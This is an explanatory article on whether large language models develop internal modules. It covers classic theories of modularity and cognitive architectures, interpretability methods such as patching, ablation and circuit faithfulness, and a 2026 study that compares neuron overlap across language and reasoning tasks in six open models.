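# Modules inside frontier language models, and whether AI systems are becoming integrated cognitive architectures

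## What counts as a module and as a cognitive architecture

Modularity is the division of a system's work among parts called modules. A module does a particular job, can be changed or removed with limited effect on other jobs, and exchanges limited information with the rest of the system. Engineers design most machines and software to be modular. Large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained without a planned internal division of labour, and researchers disagree about how far one arises anyway. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that one does arise, and that it resembles the division between language and several kinds of reasoning in the human brain.

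Developers now connect language models to memory stores, planning routines and external tools, and some call the resulting system a cognitive architecture. Psychologists and AI researchers had used that term for decades before language models existed. A system could fit this description without having modules inside its language model, and vice versa.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. For each token, the network holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is the shared channel through which earlier components influence later ones.

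Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes how much weight to give the current token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. In a sentence beginning "the keys to the cabinet", a head can carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to the position where the model predicts the verb. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number, its activation, from the hidden state and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream.

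Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers set during training. They normally stay the same across inputs, while activations are recomputed for every token. Either can serve as the unit in a search for modules. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched among individual weights, because two tasks can pass signals through the same neuron but use different weights to compute. A study of neurons may therefore find overlap where a study of weights finds separation, and both may be right.

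A plain transformer's architecture does not separate abilities, because any component can in principle affect every later one through the residual stream. If the model has modules, they come from the weight values learned in training.

### Mixture of experts

Many recent models do have a visible partition. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer's feed-forward block gives way to many smaller blocks, the experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the combined output of the routed experts for token *t* in a form equivalent to this:

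*y*(*t*) = Σₑ *p*ₑ(*t*) · Σᵢ *a*ₑᵢ(*t*) · *w*ₑᵢ

Here *p*ₑ(*t*) is the routing weight of expert *e*, which is zero if the router did not select that expert, *a*ₑᵢ(*t*) is the activation of neuron *i* within the expert, and *w*ₑᵢ is the vector that neuron adds to the output. The model does not need to run experts whose routing weight is zero. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the six open models in the study, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them on each token.

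The computation saved by using only some experts for each token is not evidence that one expert handles medicine and another handles code. A router that assigned tokens by an arbitrary rule, such as the token's first letter, would leave just as many parameters idle. Routers choose experts separately for each token in each layer that has experts, and all tokens still pass through the same attention heads. Studies conflict on whether experts specialise by subject. Some report that experts favour particular domains, while others report that routing mostly follows the identity of the token. Zhou and colleagues find that neurons for a given domain are spread over experts that also serve other domains.

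### What "module" has meant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the modern debate in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He listed nine marks of a mental module, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009): domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited accessibility to the rest of the mind, speed, informational encapsulation, shallow outputs, fixed neural architecture, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and a characteristic course of development. Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of these to an appreciable degree, and he treated encapsulation as close to essential.

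Domain specificity concerns the range of questions a system can answer, which is narrow for a face recogniser. Encapsulation concerns the information a system can use while it works. An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and its own store of information, not what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the standard example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer measures them, so the visual system apparently does not use what the viewer has just learned.

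Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense and that reasoning was not. Any piece of knowledge may be relevant when a person decides what to believe, since a fact from botany can turn out to bear on astronomy. The plausibility of a hypothesis also depends on how well it fits with everything else the person believes. An encapsulated system can't draw on all of that knowledge and belief, so on Fodor's account the central part of thought cannot be a module.

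The argument is hard to reject on Fodor's definition, and later writers who wanted modules for reasoning mostly changed the definition. The philosopher Peter Carruthers dropped strict encapsulation, allowing modules to use some but not all outside information. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, went further, defining modules by functional specialisation alone. A "physical reasoning module" in a transformer could hardly be a module in Fodor's sense. Its neurons take the whole hidden state as input, including whatever earlier layers have added, and would be encapsulated only if their weights filtered out nearly all of it. Claims about such modules therefore have to rest on one of the weaker definitions.

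Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, had approached the matter through physics and organisations. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) defines a nearly decomposable system as one in which interactions within the parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. Its example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. Listing the cubicles room by room puts the large values in square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix of rates, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

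If the building starts with uneven temperatures, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon generalizes from such cases that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to track the building's temperature over the long run.

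This makes modularity a matter of degree that depends on the chosen ε and time span. It also allows for exceptions. Simon noted that an economy divides fairly well into industries, except that consumption has strong links to most of them. The residual stream is similarly linked to most parts of a transformer.

Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems in nature. He imagined two watchmakers who each make watches of a thousand parts and lose any unfinished assembly when they are interrupted. One builds from stable subassemblies of ten parts, and the other puts all thousand parts together in one go. With a one per cent chance of interruption per part, the second takes about four thousand times as long. The parable gives much less reason to expect modules in a neural network, because training adjusts the weights jointly and interruptions don't destroy partial progress.

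### Four working criteria

These traditions and later experiments on artificial networks yield four testable criteria, each a matter of degree. The first three spell out the definition of a module given at the start, and the fourth concerns what a module is useful for.

The idea of specialisation comes from Fodor's domain specificity. A part is specialised if it contributes much more to one kind of job than to others. The job needs a careful description because "adds numbers" and "handles the first two inputs" may pick out the same neurons but are very different claims.

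Separability under ablation comes from the study of brain damage, where a patient may lose the ability to recognise faces but keep other abilities. Ablating part of a network means disabling it or replacing its activity. If ablating part A harms task 1 but not task 2, task 2 may just be easier or more robust. A double dissociation, in which ablating part B harms task 2 but not task 1, is stronger evidence that the two parts are separable.

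A weaker form of encapsulation requires only a narrow interface, meaning that a part exchanges little information with the rest of the system compared with what it processes inside. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tests how narrow that interface must be for parts to specialise. The experiment used a network made of two sub-networks of 100 neurons, each of which received an image of a handwritten digit. The whole network had to output one digit if the two had the same parity (both odd or both even) and the other digit if they did not. The sub-networks needed to exchange only a single bit, so each could have specialised in its own digit. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction *p* of possible links between the two sub-networks and measured structural modularity as *Q* = ½(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to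 ½ for two disconnected halves.

On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49, where fewer than about one in a hundred of the possible links between sub-networks are present. On the third, it rose earlier, but not by much until *Q* reached about 0.4. At *Q* = 0.35, where the sub-networks look well separated on a wiring diagram, there could be almost no specialisation. A later version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), adds that specialisation varies over time and also depends on whether the features of the environment are separable and how tight the network's resources are. The thresholds come from toy networks and will not transfer to a language model, but inferring function from wiring is risky there too.

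Reuse means that the same part performs a function wherever that function is needed. Csordás and colleagues distinguish this from specialisation, and one of their experiments shows why. They trained small networks to take four numbers and output two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, each modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each pair. They then froze the weights and learned a mask (a pattern of weights to keep or delete) for each sum that retained only the weights it required.

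In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, deleting the weights for the first of two sums cut accuracy on that sum to 2 per cent, close to guessing, and left accuracy on the second at 100 per cent. Deleting the weights for the second sum cut accuracy on it to 2 per cent and left the first at 99 per cent. This is a nearly ideal double dissociation, but both sets of weights did the same thing, because the network had learned addition twice, once for each place where the numbers came in.

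So this network meets the criterion of separability but not reuse. Whether it meets the criterion of specialisation depends on how we describe what its parts do, since each set of weights is dedicated to a pair of inputs and neither is the network's "addition module". An evaluator who relied only on the ablation result would have concluded that the network was divided by ability, when it was divided by the location of inputs and outputs.

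### Cognitive architectures

Research on cognitive architectures began from the opposite worry, that psychology was finding too many separate parts. Allen Newell, another founder of AI, argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that a theory of the mind must explain how the parts together produce behaviour, because there is "one mind that minds them all". A cognitive architecture is a proposal for how they do this, usually written as a working program. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) defines an architecture by its memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces, none of them specific to a task. Learning changes what the memories contain, but not the modules or the connections between them.

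Soar, from the early 1980s, is one of the two oldest and most widely used architectures. It has a working memory for the current situation and goals, and three long-term memories: procedural for skills, semantic for facts, and episodic for past experiences. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) uses a small task to show how these parts work together. Soar is told to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person the new word names. Rules in procedural memory parse the instruction using word meanings from semantic memory, then send a command to a spatial-visual component, which rotates the image and recognises "MOM". Soar then retrieves the identity of the mother's sister from semantic memory and its last meeting with her from episodic memory.

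Soar chooses each step through a fixed cycle. Perception and memory retrievals update working memory. All rules that match its contents then fire in parallel, and some of them propose possible actions, called operators, or evaluate the proposals. A decision procedure selects one operator, further rules apply it, and Soar sends any commands to the other modules. If the rules propose no operator, or do not determine which one to select, Soar registers an impasse and opens a substate, where it runs the same cycle to work out what to do next. Soar plans this way, without a planning module, so failing to find a planning module in a language model would not show that the model cannot plan. Soar can also write new rules into its own procedural memory, which *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) likens to a program updating its source code.

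The other long-lived architecture is ACT-R, built mainly to model human behaviour. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a set of modules for vision, hand movement, memory retrieval and goals around a central system of rules. Each module has one or more buffers that hold a single item, such as the object a person is attending to or the fact just recalled. The central system responds only to what is in the buffers and fires one rule at a time, about every 50 milliseconds. The paper explicitly links this design to Fodor's account of modules, because the information inside each module is largely encapsulated and the buffers are the narrow interface to it.

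An experiment they discuss shows what integration adds to a list of such components. People practised two tasks separately, naming the pitch of a tone aloud and pressing a key for the position of a visual signal, and then did both at once. Average response times barely rose, from 445 to 456 milliseconds for the tone and from 279 to 283 for the position. ACT-R explains this result, which a list of the modules involved would not. Both tasks need the central rule system, but at different moments, because the tone takes longer to detect.

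Integration in this sense is the degree to which components share information, learn together and depend on one another. It is compatible with modularity, and ACT-R has a good deal of both. Besides its parts, the architecture specifies where each result goes, which processes must wait for others, and how the system chooses between conflicting actions. A product diagram with boxes marked "memory", "planner" and "tools" doesn't show most of this, so it isn't enough to determine whether current agents meet the classical standard.

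### Three places to look for modules

Modules may exist in a model's trained weights. This is called emergent modularity because it arises during training without anyone designing it. Han and colleagues looked for such modules in six models ranging from 24 to 123 billion parameters by ablating the neurons that mattered most for one task and measuring performance on others.

Modules may also be components that the builders put into the model, such as experts and their router, or a lookup table attached to the main stack of layers. Others may be part of the harness, the software around a model that runs its tools, keeps its records and determines what input it receives next. Both are designed modularity, but they require different evidence. Reading a harness's code can establish that it has a separate memory, and switching that memory off tests how much the system relies on it. For a component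 inside the network, the design shows only that the component exists. Finding out what it does after training takes experiments, as Béna and Goodman's two sub-networks show.

Evidence about how an agent's harness is organised is not evidence about how the model's weights are organised, or vice versa. Suppose an agent has a planner, a critic and a memory manager, and all three are calls to the same language model with different instructions. The harness has three parts, and a developer can replace the critic without changing the planner. But the weights may not contain separate planning and criticising regions, since the same neurons may do most of the computation in all three calls. Similarly, a clean separation between language neurons and arithmetic neurons would not show whether the agent's memory and tools work together.

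Access also limits the evidence. Researchers need a model's weights to find modules in them, so the detailed studies use open models. The companies behind the leading closed models publish little about their internals, and outsiders usually know only what such a system does and what its makers disclose about the software around it. A result from an open model may suggest what to expect in a closed one, but it isn't direct evidence about the closed model.

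## Finding the parts of a network that a task uses

To test whether two tasks use separate parts of a network, researchers first have to find the parts that each task uses. They choose a unit to study, such as the neuron, and build pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different answers. They then measure how much each unit contributes to the difference between the answers. Choices at every step affect the result, so two studies of the same model can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

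### Choosing a unit

Researchers need units that are small enough to isolate a function but few enough to test. Mistral-Small-24B, the smallest model Han and colleagues studied, has about 1.3 million neurons and only 1,280 attention heads. Researchers can test heads one at a time and often guess what a head does from the tokens it attends to. Neurons allow more precision, but there are so many that researchers usually estimate their effects instead of testing each one. Neurons also exist only in the feed-forward blocks, so a study of neurons alone will miss functions that attention heads perform.

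An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found that the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71 per cent of a model's edges on average. Circuits made of whole components took up about 25 per cent of the model, because keeping a component means keeping all of its outgoing connections. Edges therefore describe a mechanism more exactly, but analysing them takes a lot of computing power, and the method could only handle models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

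Weights are an even finer unit, and Csordás and colleagues chose them because two tasks can share neurons without sharing weights. But researchers generally have to delete a weight to test it, and Hanna and colleagues know of no weight-level equivalent of the gentler patching methods described below.

Learned features are directions in a layer's output rather than physical parts. Researchers find them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the output as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A feature may correspond to something recognisable even when no single neuron does. But the autoencoder leaves some of the output unexplained, and researchers must train a separate one for each model they study.

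Even the word "neuron" means different things in different papers. Han and colleagues use it for a hidden unit inside a feed-forward block, while Hanna and colleagues use it for one number in the vector that a component outputs, so their neuron-level results measure different things.

### Building minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one detail and so have different right answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". Han and colleagues built such pairs for every task, including sums such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They required both inputs to have the same number of tokens and kept only pairs on which the model got both answers right. Because a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism to find, they also dropped a task for any model that passed fewer than 60 per cent of its pairs. Guessing would pass 25 per cent.

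Anything that both inputs engage equally cancels out. This usefully excludes parts that read English or parse the format of the question, but it can also exclude the ability being studied. One of Han and colleagues' physical reasoning tasks asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and the alternative version asks which is harder. Both versions need the same facts about bottles and bricks, so the neurons that stand out may be ones that handle "easier" and "harder". Seven of the nine physical tasks avoid this problem by changing the scenario instead, but the two scenarios then differ in many words.

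Another way to make the second input is to add random noise to the model's representation of the key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in a similar word. When they searched GPT-2 XL for the layers involved in recalling facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with swapped words, which produced hardly any peak. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, and they recommend swapping words instead.

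### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates it with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and token with the one saved from the first run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

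The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda take the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" in each run, call it *LD*, and compute:

patching effect = (*LD*(patched) − *LD*(Colosseum)) / (*LD*(Eiffel) − *LD*(Colosseum))

The result is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original lead. They prefer this to the probability of "Paris", which can miss components that work against the right answer.

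Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two directions measure different quantities. Patching into the original run also captures interactions between the component and the rest of the model. For subject-verb agreement, where the paired inputs are nearly identical, both directions ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a name-completion task whose paired inputs differed more, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, which is a good reason to keep paired inputs similar.

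Activation patching needs a separate run for each unit, which is impractical for a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each input and one backward pass, the calculation of gradients that training also uses. For neuron *i*, the estimate is:

effectᵢ ≈ (*a*ᵢ(alternative) − *a*ᵢ(original)) × ∂*L*/∂*a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the neuron's activation, and *L* is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the alternative answer. The last term is the gradient, the rate at which *L* changes as the activation changes.

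Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "The keys on the table" and 0.5 on "The key on the table", and the gradient is 0.4. The estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. Replacing 2.0 with 0.5 would therefore cut the lead of "are" over "is" by about 0.6, which nearly halves the odds of "are" over "is". A neuron that responds to plurals without influencing the verb scores near zero, and so does one that influences the verb but has the same activation on both inputs. Han and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so they would give the first neuron +0.6.

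The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two activations. If the effect levelled off below an activation of 1.5, the true effect would be only −0.2. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by computing the gradient at several points between the two inputs, but the order of the scores is still more reliable than their size.

Han and colleagues score neurons only at the last token before the answer. If a neuron detects the plural when the model processes "keys", that activity doesn't count toward its score, even if an attention head later carries the information to the end of the sentence. Their method may therefore miss some of the neurons that the task uses.

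### Localisers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find language regions in the brain with a localiser, which compares brain activity in two conditions that differ in the ability of interest. Volunteers in a scanner read sentences and lists of made-up words. Visual regions respond to both, so the regions that respond more to sentences are candidates for language regions. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this contrast to language models, selecting the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of made-up words. Setting those neurons to zero made the models perform worse.

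Hanna and colleagues doubt that this reveals a language network. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so they are likely to show a large difference in any contrast. Models depend on them so heavily that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance, and ablating them would do damage whether or not they were involved in language. A fairer control would ablate other neurons with equally large activations. A localiser also measures only a neuron's activity, not its effect on the answer. Attribution patching estimates that effect from the gradient.

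### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a task if the model fails at the task without it, but a necessary part isn't always specific to that task. In GPT-2, the first feed-forward block strongly affects the output on any task, as Zhang and Nanda note, so ablating it would harm subject-verb agreement along with every other task. Circuit finding tests whether a set of parts is sufficient, meaning that the model can still do the task when researchers ablate all the other parts.

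Hanna and colleagues estimate the effect of every edge with a refined form of attribution patching and add edges to the circuit, largest effects first, until it recovers at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. To test a candidate circuit, they run the model on the original input but replace the activity on all other edges with activity from the alternative input. The score is called faithfulness:

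*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(corrupted))

Here *m* measures the performance of the circuit, the full model, and the model when all activity comes from the alternative input. Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 logits, the model with all activity from the alternative input favours the wrong one by 4, and the circuit favours the right one by 2.8. Then *F* is 6.8/8, or 0.85. A score above 1 means the circuit leaves out parts of the model that reduce its preference for the right answer.

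"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning in activation patching. *PatchLens* calls an activation sufficient if patching it into the Colosseum run changes "Rome" to "Paris", but the rest of the model still works normally during that run. The activation may only carry the name "Eiffel" to other parts that supply the city. Han and colleagues check their neurons by ablation, but don't test whether those neurons can do a task without the other neurons. Their experiments can show that tasks depend on different neurons, but not that those neurons form the whole mechanism.

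### What to put in place of an ablated part

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the average over a collection of inputs. Resampling ablation uses the activation from another input. If that input is the other member of the minimal pair, Han and colleagues call the method counterfactual ablation. For the neuron in the example above, with the gradient fixed at 0.4, these choices give quite different results:

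| Replacement on "The keys on the table" | New activation | Estimated change in the lead of "are" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.8 |
| Mean of the two inputs | 1.25 | −0.3 |
| Resampled from a similar plural sentence | 2.0 | 0 |
| Resampled from the singular alternative | 0.5 | −0.6 |

For this neuron, zero is an even stronger sign of a singular subject than 0.5, rather than the absence of a signal. Zeroing it on "The key on the table" would therefore favour the right answer. Many activations are seldom near zero, and later layers have learned to work with their usual values. Zeroing them can disrupt processing unrelated to the task, so a drop in accuracy could come from that disruption or from the loss of something the task needs.

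Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a single scale. The dose is 1 when a neuron keeps its original activation, −1 when it takes the alternative one, and 0 halfway between. If *m* is the midpoint and Δ is the alternative activation minus the original, then setting the activation to *v* gives a dose of:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Zeroing the example neuron gives a dose of 2 × 1.25/(−1.5), or about −1.7, which overshoots a complete swap. With balanced inputs, mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be extreme for pairs whose activations differ only slightly. Ahmad and colleagues measured one of size 5.1. Resampling at random from a balanced set of similar inputs is about equally likely to leave the neuron roughly unchanged or swap it almost completely.

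Han and colleagues compared three ways of ablating neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 percentage points when counterfactual values replaced their activations, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means. Accuracy in other domains fell by less than 1 point with each method, so the neurons were selective under all three. Counterfactual values have a larger effect because they push the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy drops from studies that use different ablations therefore aren't comparable.

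### Reading an overlap score

Overlap scores can be tiny even when two tasks share far more neurons than chance would predict. In Mistral-Small-24B, 0.1 per cent of the neurons is 1,311. Two random sets of that size would share about 1.3 neurons on average, because each neuron in one set has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the other. Together the sets would contain about 2,621 different neurons, so the expected Jaccard overlap is 1.3/2,621, or 0.05 per cent. Two random sets each containing a fraction *f* of the neurons have an expected overlap of about *f*/(2 − *f*), which is roughly half of *f* when *f* is small.

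Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 3 per cent between tasks from different domains. In this model, that would mean about 76 shared neurons, which is only 6 per cent of each set but about 60 times the number expected by chance. Such sets could fairly be called largely distinct, but not independent.

Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution to find the probability of an overlap arising by chance. If *N* is the total number of units and the sets contain *n* and *K* of them, the probability of exactly *k* shared units is:

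*p*(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) · C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding the probabilities for *k* and all larger values gives the chance of an overlap of at least *k*.

This baseline is easy to beat because some parts of a model matter for almost every task. Hanna and colleagues found every feed-forward block in every task's circuit. Such shared parts did not explain all of the overlap in their study, though, since the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10 when they removed the edges common to all the circuits. A more demanding test compares tasks that should share a mechanism with tasks that should not.

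The overlap score also depends on the sizes of the sets. The circuit for a question about coloured objects contained 3 per cent of a model's edges on average, compared with 0.71 per cent for subject-verb agreement. Two circuits of those sizes can't overlap by more than about 24 per cent, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller. The cutoff also affects how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets that each contain 5 per cent of the neurons have an expected overlap of 2.6 per cent, so a score of 3 per cent would be close to chance.

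### Superposition

Overlap between the neurons that two tasks use is also hard to interpret if each neuron has several functions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. Suppose plural nouns make two neurons more active, Python code makes the first more active and the second less active, and a third feature makes only the first more active. The two neurons would then represent three features, with some interference when several occur together. The plural and Python tasks would use exactly the same neurons, even though their patterns of activity differ.

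Superposition would show up in the data as neurons that score high on two unrelated tasks. Ablating those neurons would harm both tasks, while removing only one feature's pattern would mostly harm the task that uses it. Superposition can also hide a mechanism, because when a feature is spread thinly over thousands of neurons, none of them may make the top 0.1 per cent.

Some signals are more concentrated. Ahmad and colleagues asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the judgement, with a single neuron responsible in Llama-3-8B. They studied only this task, so those neurons may also have other functions.

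Learned features are the usual remedy for superposition, but finding a feature in one layer's output doesn't establish that it affects the answer, because the next layer may partly remove it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of the families, a layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

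### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components compensate for an ablation, so the ablated part looks less important than it is. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three attention heads called name movers help write that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

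Someone who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter. The same mistake could make a model look more modular than it is. If ablating arithmetic neurons leaves physical reasoning intact, physical reasoning may not use those neurons, or it may use them but have a backup.

If ablating several parts together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, some may be backups for others. Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring the effect of ablating each head before and after they remove the name movers, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. The ranking places a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to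 about 40 per cent, which suggests that the method detects backups for particular heads rather than general disruption.

The term "self-repair" suggests that backups switch on in response to damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they are mostly at work already, as counterweights that oppose the main signal in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens with it. To test this, they varied the dose applied to the main neurons in the true-or-false task and measured how much each later component contributed to the judgement. A switch would leave the contribution flat until the dose reached some threshold, while a standing counterweight should produce a straight line:

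*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Here *own* is the contribution that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ is the strength of the link to them, which is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 components they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range.

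A component can follow this line and still look dormant. If *own* is 1 and γ is −1, the component contributes 0 in the intact model, where λ is 1, and contributes 1 when an ablation reduces λ to 0. Gong and colleagues' dormant backups and Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights may therefore often be the same kind of component. Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out components that really switch on, and most of their evidence comes from one task.

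The cancellation between layers that Patrawala and colleagues found also happens in ordinary runs, and its strength depends on how much the previous layer contributed. Ablating part of a layer can therefore weaken the next layer's correction, which hides some of the ablation's effect. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between neighbouring layers, so the cancellation can't explain its backup name movers.

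Some mechanisms may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direct test of this for circuits that handle the concept of animacy. The researchers removed each circuit from the model's graph of connections, then searched the rest of the graph again for a replacement. In all four models, the best replacement had a faithfulness near zero. The search could still have missed a backup spread over far more edges.

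## Testing whether different kinds of thinking use different neurons

Neuroscientists have found that the human brain handles language and several kinds of reasoning in largely separate networks. The language network, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly to sentences and only weakly to made-up words, arithmetic or music. People with damage confined to this network lose much of their language but can often still do arithmetic and work out what someone else believes. Reasoning about other people's beliefs and wishes draws on the theory of mind network, and predicting how objects will behave draws on an intuitive physics network. The less specialized multiple demand network responds to mathematics, logic and computer code, and its activity rises with difficulty in many kinds of task.

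In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) applied the distinction between language and thought to AI. They use "formal linguistic competence" to mean the ability to get the form of language right, including grammar, word formation and word meanings. They define it as the computations that take place within the human language network. Functional competence is the ability to use language to achieve something, which can take reasoning, world knowledge, a grasp of the situation and an understanding of other people. Models at the time wrote fluently but often reasoned badly. They suggested that separating the two competences might help.

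Most later models have no such separation built in, but training might have produced it anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that it did, and that models also separate several kinds of reasoning from one another. Hanna and colleagues found much weaker evidence of such separation.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues tested Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large-123B. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains according to the brain network they expected each task to engage. The language tasks cover grammar, plurals and word categories, and the formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short programs. The physical tasks include judging whether a rubber duck floats, and the social tasks include judging how someone feels after losing a competition.

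For each task, they selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest positive attribution scores (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). The average overlap was 12.9 per cent between two tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks from different domains. This means that two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 23 per cent of their neurons, compared with roughly 6 per cent for tasks from different domains.

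They then checked these neurons by ablation. They took the neurons for one task, ran the model on another task, and gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the second task's alternative input. If the same neurons also decide the second task, the model should tend to switch to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results for each domain varied a good deal:

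| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy loss on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

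Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Ablating language neurons hardly affected reasoning tasks, and ablating reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The evidence for a social module is much weaker. Ablating other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop from ablating neurons from other social tasks, and neither of the two ablation comparisons for this domain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146).

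Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap alone. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, so the result doesn't show how many domains there are. The ranking of task pairs by overlap was similar across the six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70.

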